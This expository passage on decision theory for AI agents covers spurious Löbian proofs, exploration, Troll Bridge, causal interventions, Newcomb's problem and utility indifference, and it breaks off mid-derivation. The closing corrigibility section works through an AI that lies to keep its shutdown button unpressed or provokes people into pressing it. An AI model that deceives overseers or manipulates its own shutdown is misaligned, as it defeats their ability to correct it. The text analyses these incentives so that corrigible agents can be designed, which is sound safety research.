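The mistake can also stay hidden for a long time. The forum discussion *Dutch-Booking CDT* includes a version of the problem in which the left path is worth 0, the right path is worth −10, and being hit by a ray is worth −1,000. An agent that conditions on going right values that path at −1,010, when its true value is −10. It goes left, which is correct. But if someone offers it 12 units to go right, it will refuse, although it would have gained 2.

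### The five-and-ten problem

Some agents go wrong even without cosmic rays, because they can work out their own behavior from their source code. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent knows that it will take the $5, conditioning on taking the $10 requires dividing by zero.

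A designer might try to avoid probabilities by having the agent rely on logical proof. Suppose the agent knows its own program and the rules of the situation, and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough will always find such a proof and take the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

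Let B be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof and take the $5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of B is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is.
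4. So if B is provable, B is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that much itself.
5. Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, shows that a system which can prove "if B is provable, then B is true" can also prove B. So B is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent has correctly proved that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing, but this is true only because it won't take the $10. Thinking for longer would not reveal an error, because the proof is valid.

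The agent above is biased, since only a proof in favor of the $5 can change what it does. A fairer design would search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it found. In this simple situation it would take the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the situation is harder to predict, a legitimate proof has to account for the complications, while a spurious one can bypass them and stay short, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

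People can also make absurd predictions about actions they know they won't take. Someone asked to imagine choosing the $5 might say she would have to be blind to do it. This is harmless because she still correctly concludes that taking the $5 would be bad. A formal agent can run into trouble because it can have equally absurd beliefs about the better option.

### Does uncertainty about logic help?

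One reply is that a realistic agent isn't certain of its own reasoning, so it can imagine taking the wrong bill without contradiction. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that it will take the larger amount and 99.99 percent sure that $10 is more than $5, and it treats these claims as independent. If it then supposes that it takes the $5, it must conclude that at least one of the claims is false.

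| Case | Probability before | Probability given that it takes the $5 |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the larger amount, and $10 is larger | 0.989901 | 0 |
| It takes the smaller amount, and $10 is larger | 0.009999 | about 0.99 |
| It takes the larger amount, and $5 is larger | 0.000099 | about 0.01 |
| It takes the smaller amount, and $5 is larger | 0.000001 | 0 |

The last case is also impossible, because the agent would then take the $10. So the agent is about 99 percent sure that it has taken the smaller bill for some reason, and its beliefs about arithmetic barely change. It can see that taking the smaller bill would be a worse choice. When it stops supposing, it goes back to its original beliefs.

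The example works because the agent considers a bad choice a hundred times as likely as a mistake about which number is bigger. If it thought it had only one chance in 100 million of taking the smaller amount, conditioning on taking the $5 would leave it 99.99 percent sure that $5 is more than $10. Logical uncertainty, like the cosmic ray, lets the agent answer the question, but the answer may not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* adds that if an agent is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem, a spurious proof can still cause trouble within that 95 percent.

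### Nobody observes an action the agent doesn't take

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows why learning from experience can fail as a safeguard, even though it might seem better than logic. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove them. It works like a betting market whose prices are the probabilities, and it adjusts them so that no trader can make unlimited profits.

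Garrabrant's agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and earns 0.5 each time it takes the 5 and 1 each time it takes the 10. It uses the market's conditional expectations to decide. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. The trader places conditional bets, which are void if the condition turns out false, and pushes the expected payoff to about 0.5 given the 5 and about 0 given the 10.

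The agent takes the 5 and earns 0.5, as the trader's bets predicted. The trader's absurd bets about the 10 are void, so it loses no money on them and can make the same bets in the next round. The agent therefore goes on taking the 5 forever. A gambler who keeps making false predictions eventually goes broke, but this trader doesn't, because the agent never takes the 10 and the predictions about it are never tested.

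One reader suggested changing the market so that it always gives each action at least a small probability. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher, replied that this wouldn't cost the trader any money. The trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10 sometimes.

Eisenstat also pointed out that a modified inductor can solve this problem. If it gives probability one to everything proven so far and respects the basic rules of logic, it will learn that taking the 10 yields 1, since that is easy to prove. But the logical inductor was meant to handle decisions where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. It is also unclear how often a real system would have anything like a dominant trader with absurd views. Eisenstat defended considering this worst case because he expects such problems to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents,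 although he called that a difficult question.

### Exploration and its cost

The obvious remedy is exploration, which means taking each available action at random with a small fixed probability, ε. Game theorists imagine trembling hands that give every move a positive probability, but an agent that explores actually makes the moves. In Garrabrant's version, if the agent gives either action a probability below ε, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes whichever one looks better. The trader now loses money whenever the agent takes the 10, and in the long run the agent takes the 5 at most a fraction ε of the time.

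The rule also stops the agent from being too sure of what it will do. According to *Embedded Agency*, exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. An agent that could tell might treat exploration as a separate situation and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. (Agents that rely on proofs have a similar safeguard, the chicken rule: if the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately.)

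In the cosmic-ray problem, exploration gives the agent a harmless explanation for taking the $100, but this only helps if exploration is common enough compared with faults. If rays cause the choice one time in a million and exploration causes it one time in a billion, the agent still values the $100 at about −$899. Exploration must cause the choice more than 9.1 times in a million for the agent to prefer the $100 to the $1. So a designer has to estimate how often the agent malfunctions before deciding how rare exploration can be.

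Exploration is worth keeping rare because some actions are disastrous even once. If an agent that explores has the option of pressing a button that destroys the world, it will eventually press it. If the chance of pressing it is one in a thousand at each decision, the chance that the agent has pressed it is about 63 percent after 1,000 decisions and more than 99.99 percent after 10,000.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, the AI researcher Abram Demski uses the same button to argue against forced exploration. He would prefer an agent to experiment only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Such an agent won't press the button if it suspects what the button does. But he acknowledges that guarantees about what the agent would learn need some assumption about traps, for example that the agent is confident there are none. This kind of exploration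 also doesn't help an agent already stuck in the cosmic-ray problem, because the agent expects that taking the $100 would teach it only that a ray has struck.

### Taking an action at random and choosing it

Even where exploration is safe, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code, will reject any applicant who would steal from the building. But the interviewer might overlook or forgive a tendency to steal at random on very rare nights. An agent that steals only when exploring could therefore learn that stealing is profitable. If it then made stealing its policy, the interviewer would notice and reject it.

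Garrabrant has a numerical example. The agent again takes a 5 or a 10 and scores that many points. It also gets 100 points multiplied by the probability that its own logical inductor gave to its taking the 5. (He divides all the scores by 1,000, which makes no difference to the choice.) If the agent explores 1 percent of the time, the scores are:

| The agent's habit | Predicted chance of taking the 5 | Score for taking the 5 | Score for taking the 10 |
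|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always takes the 5 | 99% | 104 | 109 |
| Nearly always takes the 10 | 1% | 6 | 11 |

An agent that habitually takes the 5 scores about 104 points instead of 11. But whatever its habit, the agent finds when it explores that taking the 10 scores 5 points more than taking the 5, because the prediction is the same whether or not it explores. So it learns to take the 10, the prediction changes, and it ends up with 11 points. Similarly, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it will find that its random betrayals benefit it. It will learn to betray as a policy, and the opponent will learn to do the same.

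Some philosophers would say that the agent is right to take the 10, since taking the 5 once doesn't change a prediction that has already been made. Even so, the agent has learned nothing from exploration about what a policy of taking the 5 would earn. Conditioning on an action combines all the ways the agent might come to take it, and if nearly all of them are random, the result describes random actions. This matters only when something in the world responds to the agent's reasons or habits. A rock, for example, moves the same way whether the agent kicks it deliberately or at random.

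### Troll Bridge

Demski thinks the most serious problem for evidential decision theory is Troll Bridge, a puzzle presented by Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge as the agent crosses if the agent's axioms for arithmetic are inconsistent, meaning that they lead to a contradiction. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. Hardly any mathematician thinks the axioms are inconsistent, so the agent ought to cross.

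But an agent that evaluates crossing by conditioning, and that accepts whatever it can prove, will refuse. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason like this:

1. Suppose D is provable, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. An agent that has proved D expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It would cross only if its axioms also led it to the opposite conclusion, so they must be inconsistent.
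3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
4. So if D is provable, D is true. By Löb's theorem, D is provable, and the agent stays where it is.

The agent treats crossing as a sign that its logic is broken, much as the other agent treated taking the $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray. But here, doubt about its own choice no longer helps. In the cosmic-ray problem, the agent recovered once its chance of deliberately taking the $100 reached 9.1 times the chance of a fault. At the bridge, the agent gives D probability one because it has proved D. It refuses to cross even if it thinks the chance that arithmetic is inconsistent is only one in a trillion. Demski says he would find the refusal reasonable if it depended on the agent having serious doubts about arithmetic, but he is troubled that the agent refuses regardless of its prior.

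Demski distinguishes Troll Bridge from an easier puzzle in which the troll punishes exploration. An agent that learns only from rewards, and starts out thinking the bridge is dangerous, will cross only when it explores. The bridge blows up each time, which seems to confirm the agent's fear. But an agent that starts out optimistic crosses deliberately, gets its reward and keeps crossing. The outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs, so he regards this as a weakness of exploration and a less severe problem than Troll Bridge.

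An agent could also escape by being a little careless about logic, so that it isn't always certain of what it has proved. Demski considers this unprincipled, because the agent would make worse decisions if it improved its reasoning. The agent could instead evaluate actions by counterfactual expectations unrelated to its conditional ones. Demski rejects this too, because he argues that such an agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss.

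He proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other. Suppose its counterfactual expectations happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, the same as its conditional ones. If the agent had proved D, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It would then cross anyway, with its axioms intact, and the troll would do nothing. So step 2 of the argument fails, and the agent never proves D. Without that proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10. Nobody can exploit the difference between the two with bets, because they would differ only in a situation that never arises.

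A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would be punishing anyone who doesn't decide by conditioning, and since agents that decide by conditioning don't cross either, nobody should cross that bridge. It is harder to explain why the two expectations would agree, which they simply do in his example. He hopes for a theory in which they gradually converge as the agent learns, without being logically required to match at every moment, but says he hasn't worked one out in detail.

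### Should an agent predict its own choice?

All of these problems begin when an agent assigns a probability to its own action. Some philosophers think it shouldn't do this while deciding. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Spohn argued that a decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts it evaluates. Alan Hájek and the decision theorist James Joyce disagree.

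Philosophers often measure a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she would bet. Levi argues that this fails when the bet is about her own choice. Suppose a woman is choosing between $1 and $100, and a bookmaker offers her a free bet that pays $500 if she takes the $1. She will accept the bet and take the $1, however improbable she thought that choice was a minute earlier. She accepts because she wants the $500, so the bookmaker can't infer from her bet what she had expected to do.

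Levi also argued that someone who predicts her own choice has nothing left to decide. If she is sure that she will choose rationally, and works out that only taking the $100 is rational, she must be certain that she won't take the $1. Taking the $1 is then impossible from her point of view, so it isn't one of her options. Her situation resembles that of the evidential agent that never considers an action of probability zero, but Levi concludes that she should not have made the prediction.

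Hájek rejects such arguments in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. The betting argument is easier to answer. A bet that changes the probability it is meant to measure is like a thermometer that warms the water it is measuring. The thermometer is a bad one, but the water still has a temperature. People also seem to need probabilities for their own actions. A woman who hasn't decided whether to go to a party can still estimate how many guests will be there, and her estimate has to allow for her own possible attendance. Levi's other argument assumes that the agent is completely certain she will choose rationally, and few people are.

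Joyce's theory of choice directly uses an agent's probabilities for its own acts. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to a story in which Death, who predicts people perfectly, will be waiting for a man wherever he goes tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or pay the equivalent of $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. If he reasons causally, he treats Death's location as fixed, so the more confident he is that he will stay, the more he wants to leave. On Joyce's theory, he adjusts his probabilities until neither city looks better, which happens at 50.05 percent for staying and 49.95 percent for fleeing. He couldn't describe this balance without probabilities for his own acts. Yudkowsky and Soares think he should stay and save the $1,000, since Death will find him either way.

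Joyce has also argued that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, because the decision is hers to make. In the cosmic-ray problem, this would let her disregard her long record of taking the $1. If she thinks there is even one chance in a million that she will deliberately take the $100, she takes it, so her record was a poor guide to what she would do.

If Levi and Spohn are right, an evidential agent can't use the ratio formula for its own actions, but it could still use a conditional probability system like those in the last section. It could hold that the probability of a fault, given that it takes the $100, is one in a billion. That solves the cosmic-ray problem, but the rules for such systems would equally allow 99 percent, so the agent would need some other reason to choose the sensible value. That reason would be that taking the $100 doesn't cause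 cosmic rays.

An AI may also be unable to set aside its predictions of its own actions the way a person might. *Embedded Agency* points out that a standard Bayesian agent gives probability one to every logical truth, including what a known program will do in a known situation. So an agent that knows its own source code would know its action before deciding on it. Real systems can't work out every logical truth, but they may still predict themselves well enough to have the same problem.

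## Does it help to intervene on the event instead of conditioning on it?

When the agent in the cosmic-ray problem supposed that it took the $100, it reasoned backwards from the action to a cause and inferred that a ray had struck it. An agent can avoid this by intervening, which means setting the event directly in a causal model and leaving its causes unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the rules for doing this.

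### Setting an event by hand

A causal model consists of some variables, arrows from each direct cause to its effects, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Suppose a storm can break the wire, and a broken wire sets off an alarm:

storm → wire failure → alarm

The numbers in this example are invented. There is a storm on one day in 100. The wire fails on one stormy day in 1,000 and on one calm day in a million. The alarm sounds 99 percent of the time if the wire has failed, and one time in 1,000 if it hasn't.

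If the agent conditions on a failure, it compares the two ways a failure could happen. A storm and a failure coincide on one day in 100,000, and a failure on a calm day has a probability of 0.99 in a million. So the probability of a storm, given the failure, is:

P(storm|failure) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.00000099) ≈ 0.91

To intervene, the agent follows the procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe:

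1. Find the variable to change, which here is the wire failure.
2. Remove every arrow that leads into it, which here is the arrow from the storm.
3. Set the variable to the chosen value.
4. Work out the effects, using the same tables as before.

Pearl writes the result as P(storm|do(failure)). It is 0.01, because nothing now connects the failure to the weather.

| | Beforehand | Conditional on a failure | After setting a failure by hand |
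|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a storm | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| Probability that the alarm sounds | 0.1% | 99% | 99% |

In the last column, the agent never used the probability of a failure. It would get the same answer if the wire failed once in a trillion years, so the probability doesn't need to stay above some safe minimum. If the model includes a one-in-a-million chance that somebody swapped the wire, intervening leaves that chance unchanged. An agent unsure which causal model is right can intervene in each one and average the results, weighted by its existing confidence in each model, so a model in which it is being deceived gains no weight.

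This also solves the cosmic-ray problem. Intervening on the action leaves the probability of a ray at one in a billion, so the agent values taking the $100 at almost exactly $100.

### Lewis's small miracles

Pearl's rules don't describe what the world would be like if the wire had failed but its causes were unchanged. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives one answer, on which "if E had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible worlds containing E that are most similar to ours.

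Lewis imagines President Nixon pressing a button that launches a nuclear attack through a fully automatic system. Lewis assumes that the world is deterministic, meaning that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything else. If Nixon didn't press the button, then a world where he did must break one of our laws or have a different past. Lewis calls a violation of our laws a miracle, and compares four kinds of world.

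| What happens in the world | How it differs from ours |
|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and there is a war | One small miracle, with an identical past |
| Nixon presses the button without any miracle | The past is different all the way back |
| Nixon presses the button, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small miracles, with traces of what he did |
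| Nixon presses the button, and then the signal and every trace of his action vanish | A huge miracle, after which the world is the same as ours |

Most people would agree that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a war. To get this result, Lewis ranks the criteria for how similar a world is to ours. The most important is avoiding large, widespread miracles, the second is matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small miracles. An approximate match counts for little or nothing. The closest world is then the one with one small miracle and a war, because its past matches ours exactly until just before Nixon acts.

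The ranking also rules out most reasoning from effects back to causes, which Lewis calls backtracking. For example, suppose Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could also say that if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts either answer in a suitable context, but thinks people normally hold the past fixed.

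### Are the miracles necessary?

Lewis argued that the past stays fixed because preventing an event takes a much smaller miracle than undoing it afterwards, when many traces would also need changing. He didn't want to hold the past fixed by definition, because that would rule out time travel without argument and wouldn't cover suppositions about no particular time, such as kangaroos having no tails.

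Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's ranking of possible worlds often gives no reason to prefer one that keeps our past. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Played in reverse, this process would show the egg uncooking itself and leaping into its shell, pushed by vibrations in the pan and waves in the air that converge at exactly the right moment. Moving a few molecules in the pan would spoil this coordination. So if we make that tiny change at 8:05 and run the laws backwards, we get a past in which the egg just sat in the pan and Gretta never cracked it. This world matches ours perfectly after 8:05 and, like a world that keeps our past, needs only a small miracle.

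Miracles also cause trouble when an agent bases its choices on them. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, describes a person who is certain that the world is deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. She can choose between two bets:

| | No miracle happens | A miracle happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet A. But suppose she uses causal decision theory and agrees with Lewis about counterfactuals. If she is going to take A, she thinks taking B would have required a miracle and paid $11. If she is going to take B, she thinks taking A would have required a miracle and paid nothing. B looks better either way, so she takes it and wins $1.

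Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, keeps the actual laws and gives up the assumption that the past would have been exactly the same. Lewis had doubted that two lawful histories could stay close together for long, since small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so if the past is finite, there is always a starting state close enough to the actual one that history stays as similar as we like for as long as we like. The differences can be too small to affect anything we normally hold fixed, such as what somebody had for breakfast. But Gallow can raise a problem for this view too, using a bet on the exact initial state of the universe.

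Gallow's own solution is that neither the laws nor the past would have been different if we had chosen differently, because our choices influence neither. Intervening on the choice in a causal model gives the same result, as long as no arrow runs from the choice to the laws or the past. But the same laws and the same past together imply the same choice, so Gallow must deny that if two things would have been true, whatever follows from them together would have been true too.

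The designer with the wire can avoid most of this dispute. A burst of noise strong enough to stop a signal doesn't break any law of nature, so he doesn't need a miracle. He can suppose that some molecules in the wire were moving differently. It hardly matters to him whether they were also moving slightly differently earlier, as long as he isn't supposing that someone forged an inspection record. Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, think the whole debate over miracles underestimates how much the meaning of a counterfactual depends on its context.

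### What the agent still has to know

The result of an intervention is only as reliable as the causal model. Records of storms and failures alone can't show whether storms cause failures or failures cause storms. A model in which failures cause storms would fit the records equally well, and intervening to cause a failure in that model would raise the probability of a storm to 91 percent. People know that broken wires don't cause storms, but an agent may not know the direction of causation between less familiar variables.

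A missing arrow can be harder to spot. Suppose storms also interfere with the alarm, so that after a failure it sounds 99 percent of the time on calm days but only half the time in a storm. Most failures happen in storms, so an agent that checks past failures will find that the alarm sounded after about 54 percent of them. If it leaves out the arrow from the storm to the alarm, it will use that figure to predict the result of its intervention. The right figure is 98.5 percent, because nearly every day is calm. To calculate it, the agent has to know how the alarm responds to a failure on a calm day, and such failures happen only about once in a million days.

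Rare events always cause this difficulty. Intervening on E doesn't require E to be probable, but the agent still has to predict what E would lead to. If E has never happened, the agent has to rely on its understanding of how things work, and experience won't have corrected its mistakes. For the same reason, the trader in Garrabrant's market could keep making absurd predictions about an untried action.

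The designer must also decide where to intervene. If he sets the wire to "failed", the signal never reaches the detonator. If he sets the explosives to "not exploded", the detonator still fires, and the AI has to plan for a building full of unexploded charges. The choice is harder when the event is the agent's own action. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a computer contains transistors but no single variable called "the agent's action". The designer could treat the action as one variable, but this might leave out side effects, such as a long calculation overheating the machine. If the agent runs on several machines, it may also be unclear where the agent ends and its environment begins.

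A physicist could avoid choosing variables by replacing one chunk of atoms with another and applying the laws of physics from there. The forum post *Why are counterfactuals elusive* calls this a well-defined kind of counterfactual, but argues that it isn't what people intuitively mean by one.

Even if the model and the cut are right, the people in the supposed world may notice that something is wrong. In Lewis's world where the signal vanishes, Nixon trembles and wonders what happened, his fingerprints are on the button, and the click is on tape. Similarly, an engineer who presses the button and sees no explosion doesn't know that the AI produced the failure by intervening, so she conditions on what she sees. With the numbers used for the wire at the start, she becomes 99 percent sure that somebody swapped the wire.

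An AI that predicts her well will expect her to look for a saboteur or, as Christiano feared, to panic and turn the machine off. The AI doesn't believe in the saboteur, but it has to plan around her belief in one. To keep her from noticing, the designer would have to change her memory and every record of the button press, which amounts to Lewis's huge miracle.

### Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory uses interventions to value actions. It has the same formula as evidential decision theory, except that it replaces P(o|a) with P(o|do(a)):

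V(a) = P(o₁|do(a)) × U(o₁) + P(o₂|do(a)) × U(o₂) + …

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the advantages of intervening with a blackmail attempt. An AI that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. He sends a letter asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the AI will pay when it gets the letter. The letter explains all this.

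An evidential agent reasons that if it refuses, there must be a scandal, and if it pays, there isn't one. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher can therefore collect the money 99.6 percent of the time. A causal agent sees that paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, so it refuses.

Ignoring such correlations can also be expensive. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and a clear one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential agent calculates:

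V(closed box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

A causal agent cuts the arrow into its own choice, so setting the choice by hand doesn't change the prediction. If p is its probability that the closed box is full, it calculates:

V(closed box) = p × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

A causal agent takes both boxes whatever p is and usually leaves with $1,000, while an evidential agent usually leaves with $1 million. The two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because an evidential agent takes only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

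Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. By the time the agent chooses, the money is either in the closed box or not, and leaving $1,000 behind doesn't help. They accuse the evidential agent of choosing whatever would be good news. Arbital gives the example of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a healthy cat can't infect anyone, but it is evidence of already being infected, so an evidential agent might refuse to do it. Most people would think this silly, but the argument for taking only the closed box has the same form.

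Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI could often face something like Newcomb's problem, because its programmers know how it works. They imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with programmers who can predict its choice with 90 percent accuracy. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the programmers do whatever they expect the AI to do, an AI that cooperates gets 1.8 on average and one that defects gets 1.2. A causal agent treats the programmers' choice as fixed, calculates that defecting earns it 1 more whatever they choose, and defects.

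The result depends on which event the agent intervenes on. Arbital describes logical decision theories, in which the agent intervenes on the output of its decision algorithm instead of on its physical action. The predictor worked out what that algorithm would do, so changing the algorithm's output changes both the prediction and the choice, and the agent takes only the closed box. The agent also refuses to pay blackmailers like the researcher and is willing to pet the cat. But this approach requires a causal model that includes logical facts, and according to Arbital, nobody has a general method for building one.

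### Un-manipulable counterfactuals

With un-manipulable counterfactuals, the AI conditions on a random event that it can't influence. Armstrong suggested using a chaotic process, or a past result that someone has recorded but not yet revealed. If the outcome, X, is 1, something the designer cares about happens, such as a change to the AI's goals. The AI plans for the case where X is 0. Armstrong wanted X to almost certainly be 1.

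Soares objected in the comments that this amounts to causal decision theory. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor is right if X is 1, but its prediction has nothing to do with the agent's choice if X is 0. An agent that conditions on X being 0 treats its choice as unrelated to the prediction, so it takes both boxes. Armstrong replied that he intended the method for outside events that could have turned out differently, such as somebody pressing a button, and not for an agent's own decisions. Christiano agreed with Soares that using these counterfactuals to make decisions gives causal decision theory, and said he had already posted a version of the theory based on the same idea.

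The two points concern different uses of the method, and both hold. Randomness can have the same effect as cutting an arrow in a causal graph. In a medical trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so getting it is no longer evidence of how sick a patient was beforehand. Conditioning on treatment within the trial therefore gives the same answer as intervening on it. If a random event cuts the link between an agent's choice and a prediction, the agent will ignore the prediction, just as a causal agent does. If the random event only decides whether a button is connected, Newcomb's problem doesn't arise.

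Armstrong's method has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Pearl's. The designer builds the cut into the world, so the AI doesn't need a correct causal model to find it. But the AI still conditions on X = 0, so the probability of that event can't safely go below some bound, and Armstrong wants X = 1 to be almost certain, which pushes the probability of X = 0 towards that bound. The designer could try to make the AI so confident in its model of the world that it dismisses skeptical hypotheses, but Christiano warned that this can quickly lead to strange results too. He thought it natural to condition on reasonably likely events.

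### How people reason about counterfactuals

If a designer tells an AI to plan as if the wire had failed, it matters whether people would interpret this as an intervention. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, studied how people understand such suppositions. In their example, cooking bacon usually sets off a smoke alarm, which disturbs the neighbors, and one day all three things happen. If someone had disabled the alarm that day, there would probably still have been bacon, but if we only imagine finding the alarm silent, perhaps nobody was cooking.

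In his model of counterfactuals, Pearl always treats the supposition as an intervention. He also assumes that hidden background conditions, such as the air currents that carry the smoke, stay as they were. Lucas and Kemp relax both assumptions. In their model, each hidden condition keeps its actual value with probability s, which they call stability, and otherwise takes a new value at random.

Suppose s is 0.5, people cook bacon on 90 percent of days, and the air currents carry the smoke to the alarm 90 percent of the time. The bacon and the right air currents then each have a 95 percent chance of occurring on the imagined day. If someone disables the alarm, the probability of bacon stays at 95 percent. If we instead find the alarm silent, at least one of the two must be missing, so the probability of bacon falls to 0.0475/0.0975, or about 49 percent.

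Lucas and Kemp tested this model in six experiments. They told participants how some hormones in mice cause others, then described a particular mouse and asked what would have been true of it if one hormone had been different. Participants answered yes or no and rated their confidence, which the researchers converted into probabilities. The analysis included only the 64 of 111 people in the main group who correctly answered every question that had an obvious answer. Each of them took part in all six experiments.

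In the second experiment, hormone A causes B, B causes C, and the mouse has all three. Participants were more likely to think that A would still be present if a special diet had prevented B than if they had observed that B was absent. So they did treat interventions and observations differently. Other experiments showed that people don't always imagine the smallest change. When two common hormones could each have caused a third, participants tended to think that both would have been present, although one would have been enough to cause it.

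Lucas and Kemp compared their model with four others, using a single stability of 0.53 for all six experiments.

| Model | Correlation with average judgments |
|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's model | 0.95 |
| A mixture of Pearl's model and one that ignores what actually happened | 0.83 |
| Rips's model, which allows only minimal changes | 0.70 |
| A model that ignores what actually happened | 0.66 |
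| Pearl's model | 0.21 |

The comparison puts Pearl's model at a disadvantage because it often gives probabilities of zero or one when people are unsure. But even after Lucas and Kemp allowed for random guessing, its errors were still more than twice as large as those of their own model. Their model also wrongly predicted the same answer for observations and interventions when two hormones were unrelated, whereas participants gave average probabilities of 0.53 and 0.72. On data from earlier experiments by Rips, it did about as well as his model, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85.

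We can also apply the model to the storm example. Suppose the day was actually calm and the wire was sound. With a stability of 0.53, and one hidden condition each for the weather and the wire, imagining that we observed a failure makes the probability of a storm about 91 percent. That is as high as ordinary conditioning makes it, even though the model tends to preserve what actually happened. If someone cut the wire instead, the probability of a storm would be about 0.5 percent.

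The wording of a counterfactual can affect whether people interpret it as an observation or an intervention. Lucas and Kemp describe an experiment by Rips and Edwards in which people tended to treat "if the component had not operated" as an observation and "if the component had failed" as an intervention.

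## What happens when an agent is built to act as if its shutdown button will not be pressed?

A designer can make an AI plan for an event it doesn't expect by changing its goals without changing its beliefs. Utility indifference does this by correcting the AI's utility function so that the AI has no reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. The corrected AI may know that somebody is about to press the button, but it acts like an AI that has conditioned on the button not being pressed, which could be extremely improbable.

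Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) proposed the method for an AI with explosives inside its machine. If the AI values being blown up as highly as rebelling successfully, it will probably leave the detonator alone even if it rebels, because that plan is simpler. Armstrong wanted a correction that would work even if nobody understood the AI's goals.

### Making shutdown as good as carrying on

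In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. They want an AI that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, has no incentive to cause or prevent that, and builds only machines that also obey the button. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

It is hard to give the AI one goal for normal operation and another for shutdown, because it will try to bring about whichever outcome is worth more to it. Suppose its normal work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 20, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will press the button. If the AI behaves normally, it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20, or 92. If a lie would lower its total by 1 but ensure that nobody pressed the button, it could get 99, so it lies. If shutting down is worth 150 instead, it can expect 105 by behaving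 normally and 150 by provoking people into pressing the button.

Setting the value of shutdown to 100 would remove both incentives, but only for a while. If the AI won a lottery, carrying on would be worth more than 100, and it would again have an incentive to protect itself. The correction therefore has to change with the AI's prospects.

### What the corrected agent maximizes

Let u be the agent's normal utility function and v the one that rewards a safe shutdown. Let s be 1 if somebody presses the button and 0 otherwise. The agent takes an action a, learns whether somebody has pressed the button, and then acts again. E[u | s=0; a] is the expected value of u if the agent takes action a, conditional on nobody pressing the button. The semicolon separates s=0, which the agent conditions on, from a, whose effects it works out causally, as if by intervention.

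Soares and colleagues define the corrected utility U as follows:

- If s = 0, U = u.
- If s = 1, U = v − E[v | s=1; a] + E[u | s=0; a].

The second line takes away what the agent expected to get from a shutdown and pays it what it would have expected without one. The expected value of U then follows in three steps:

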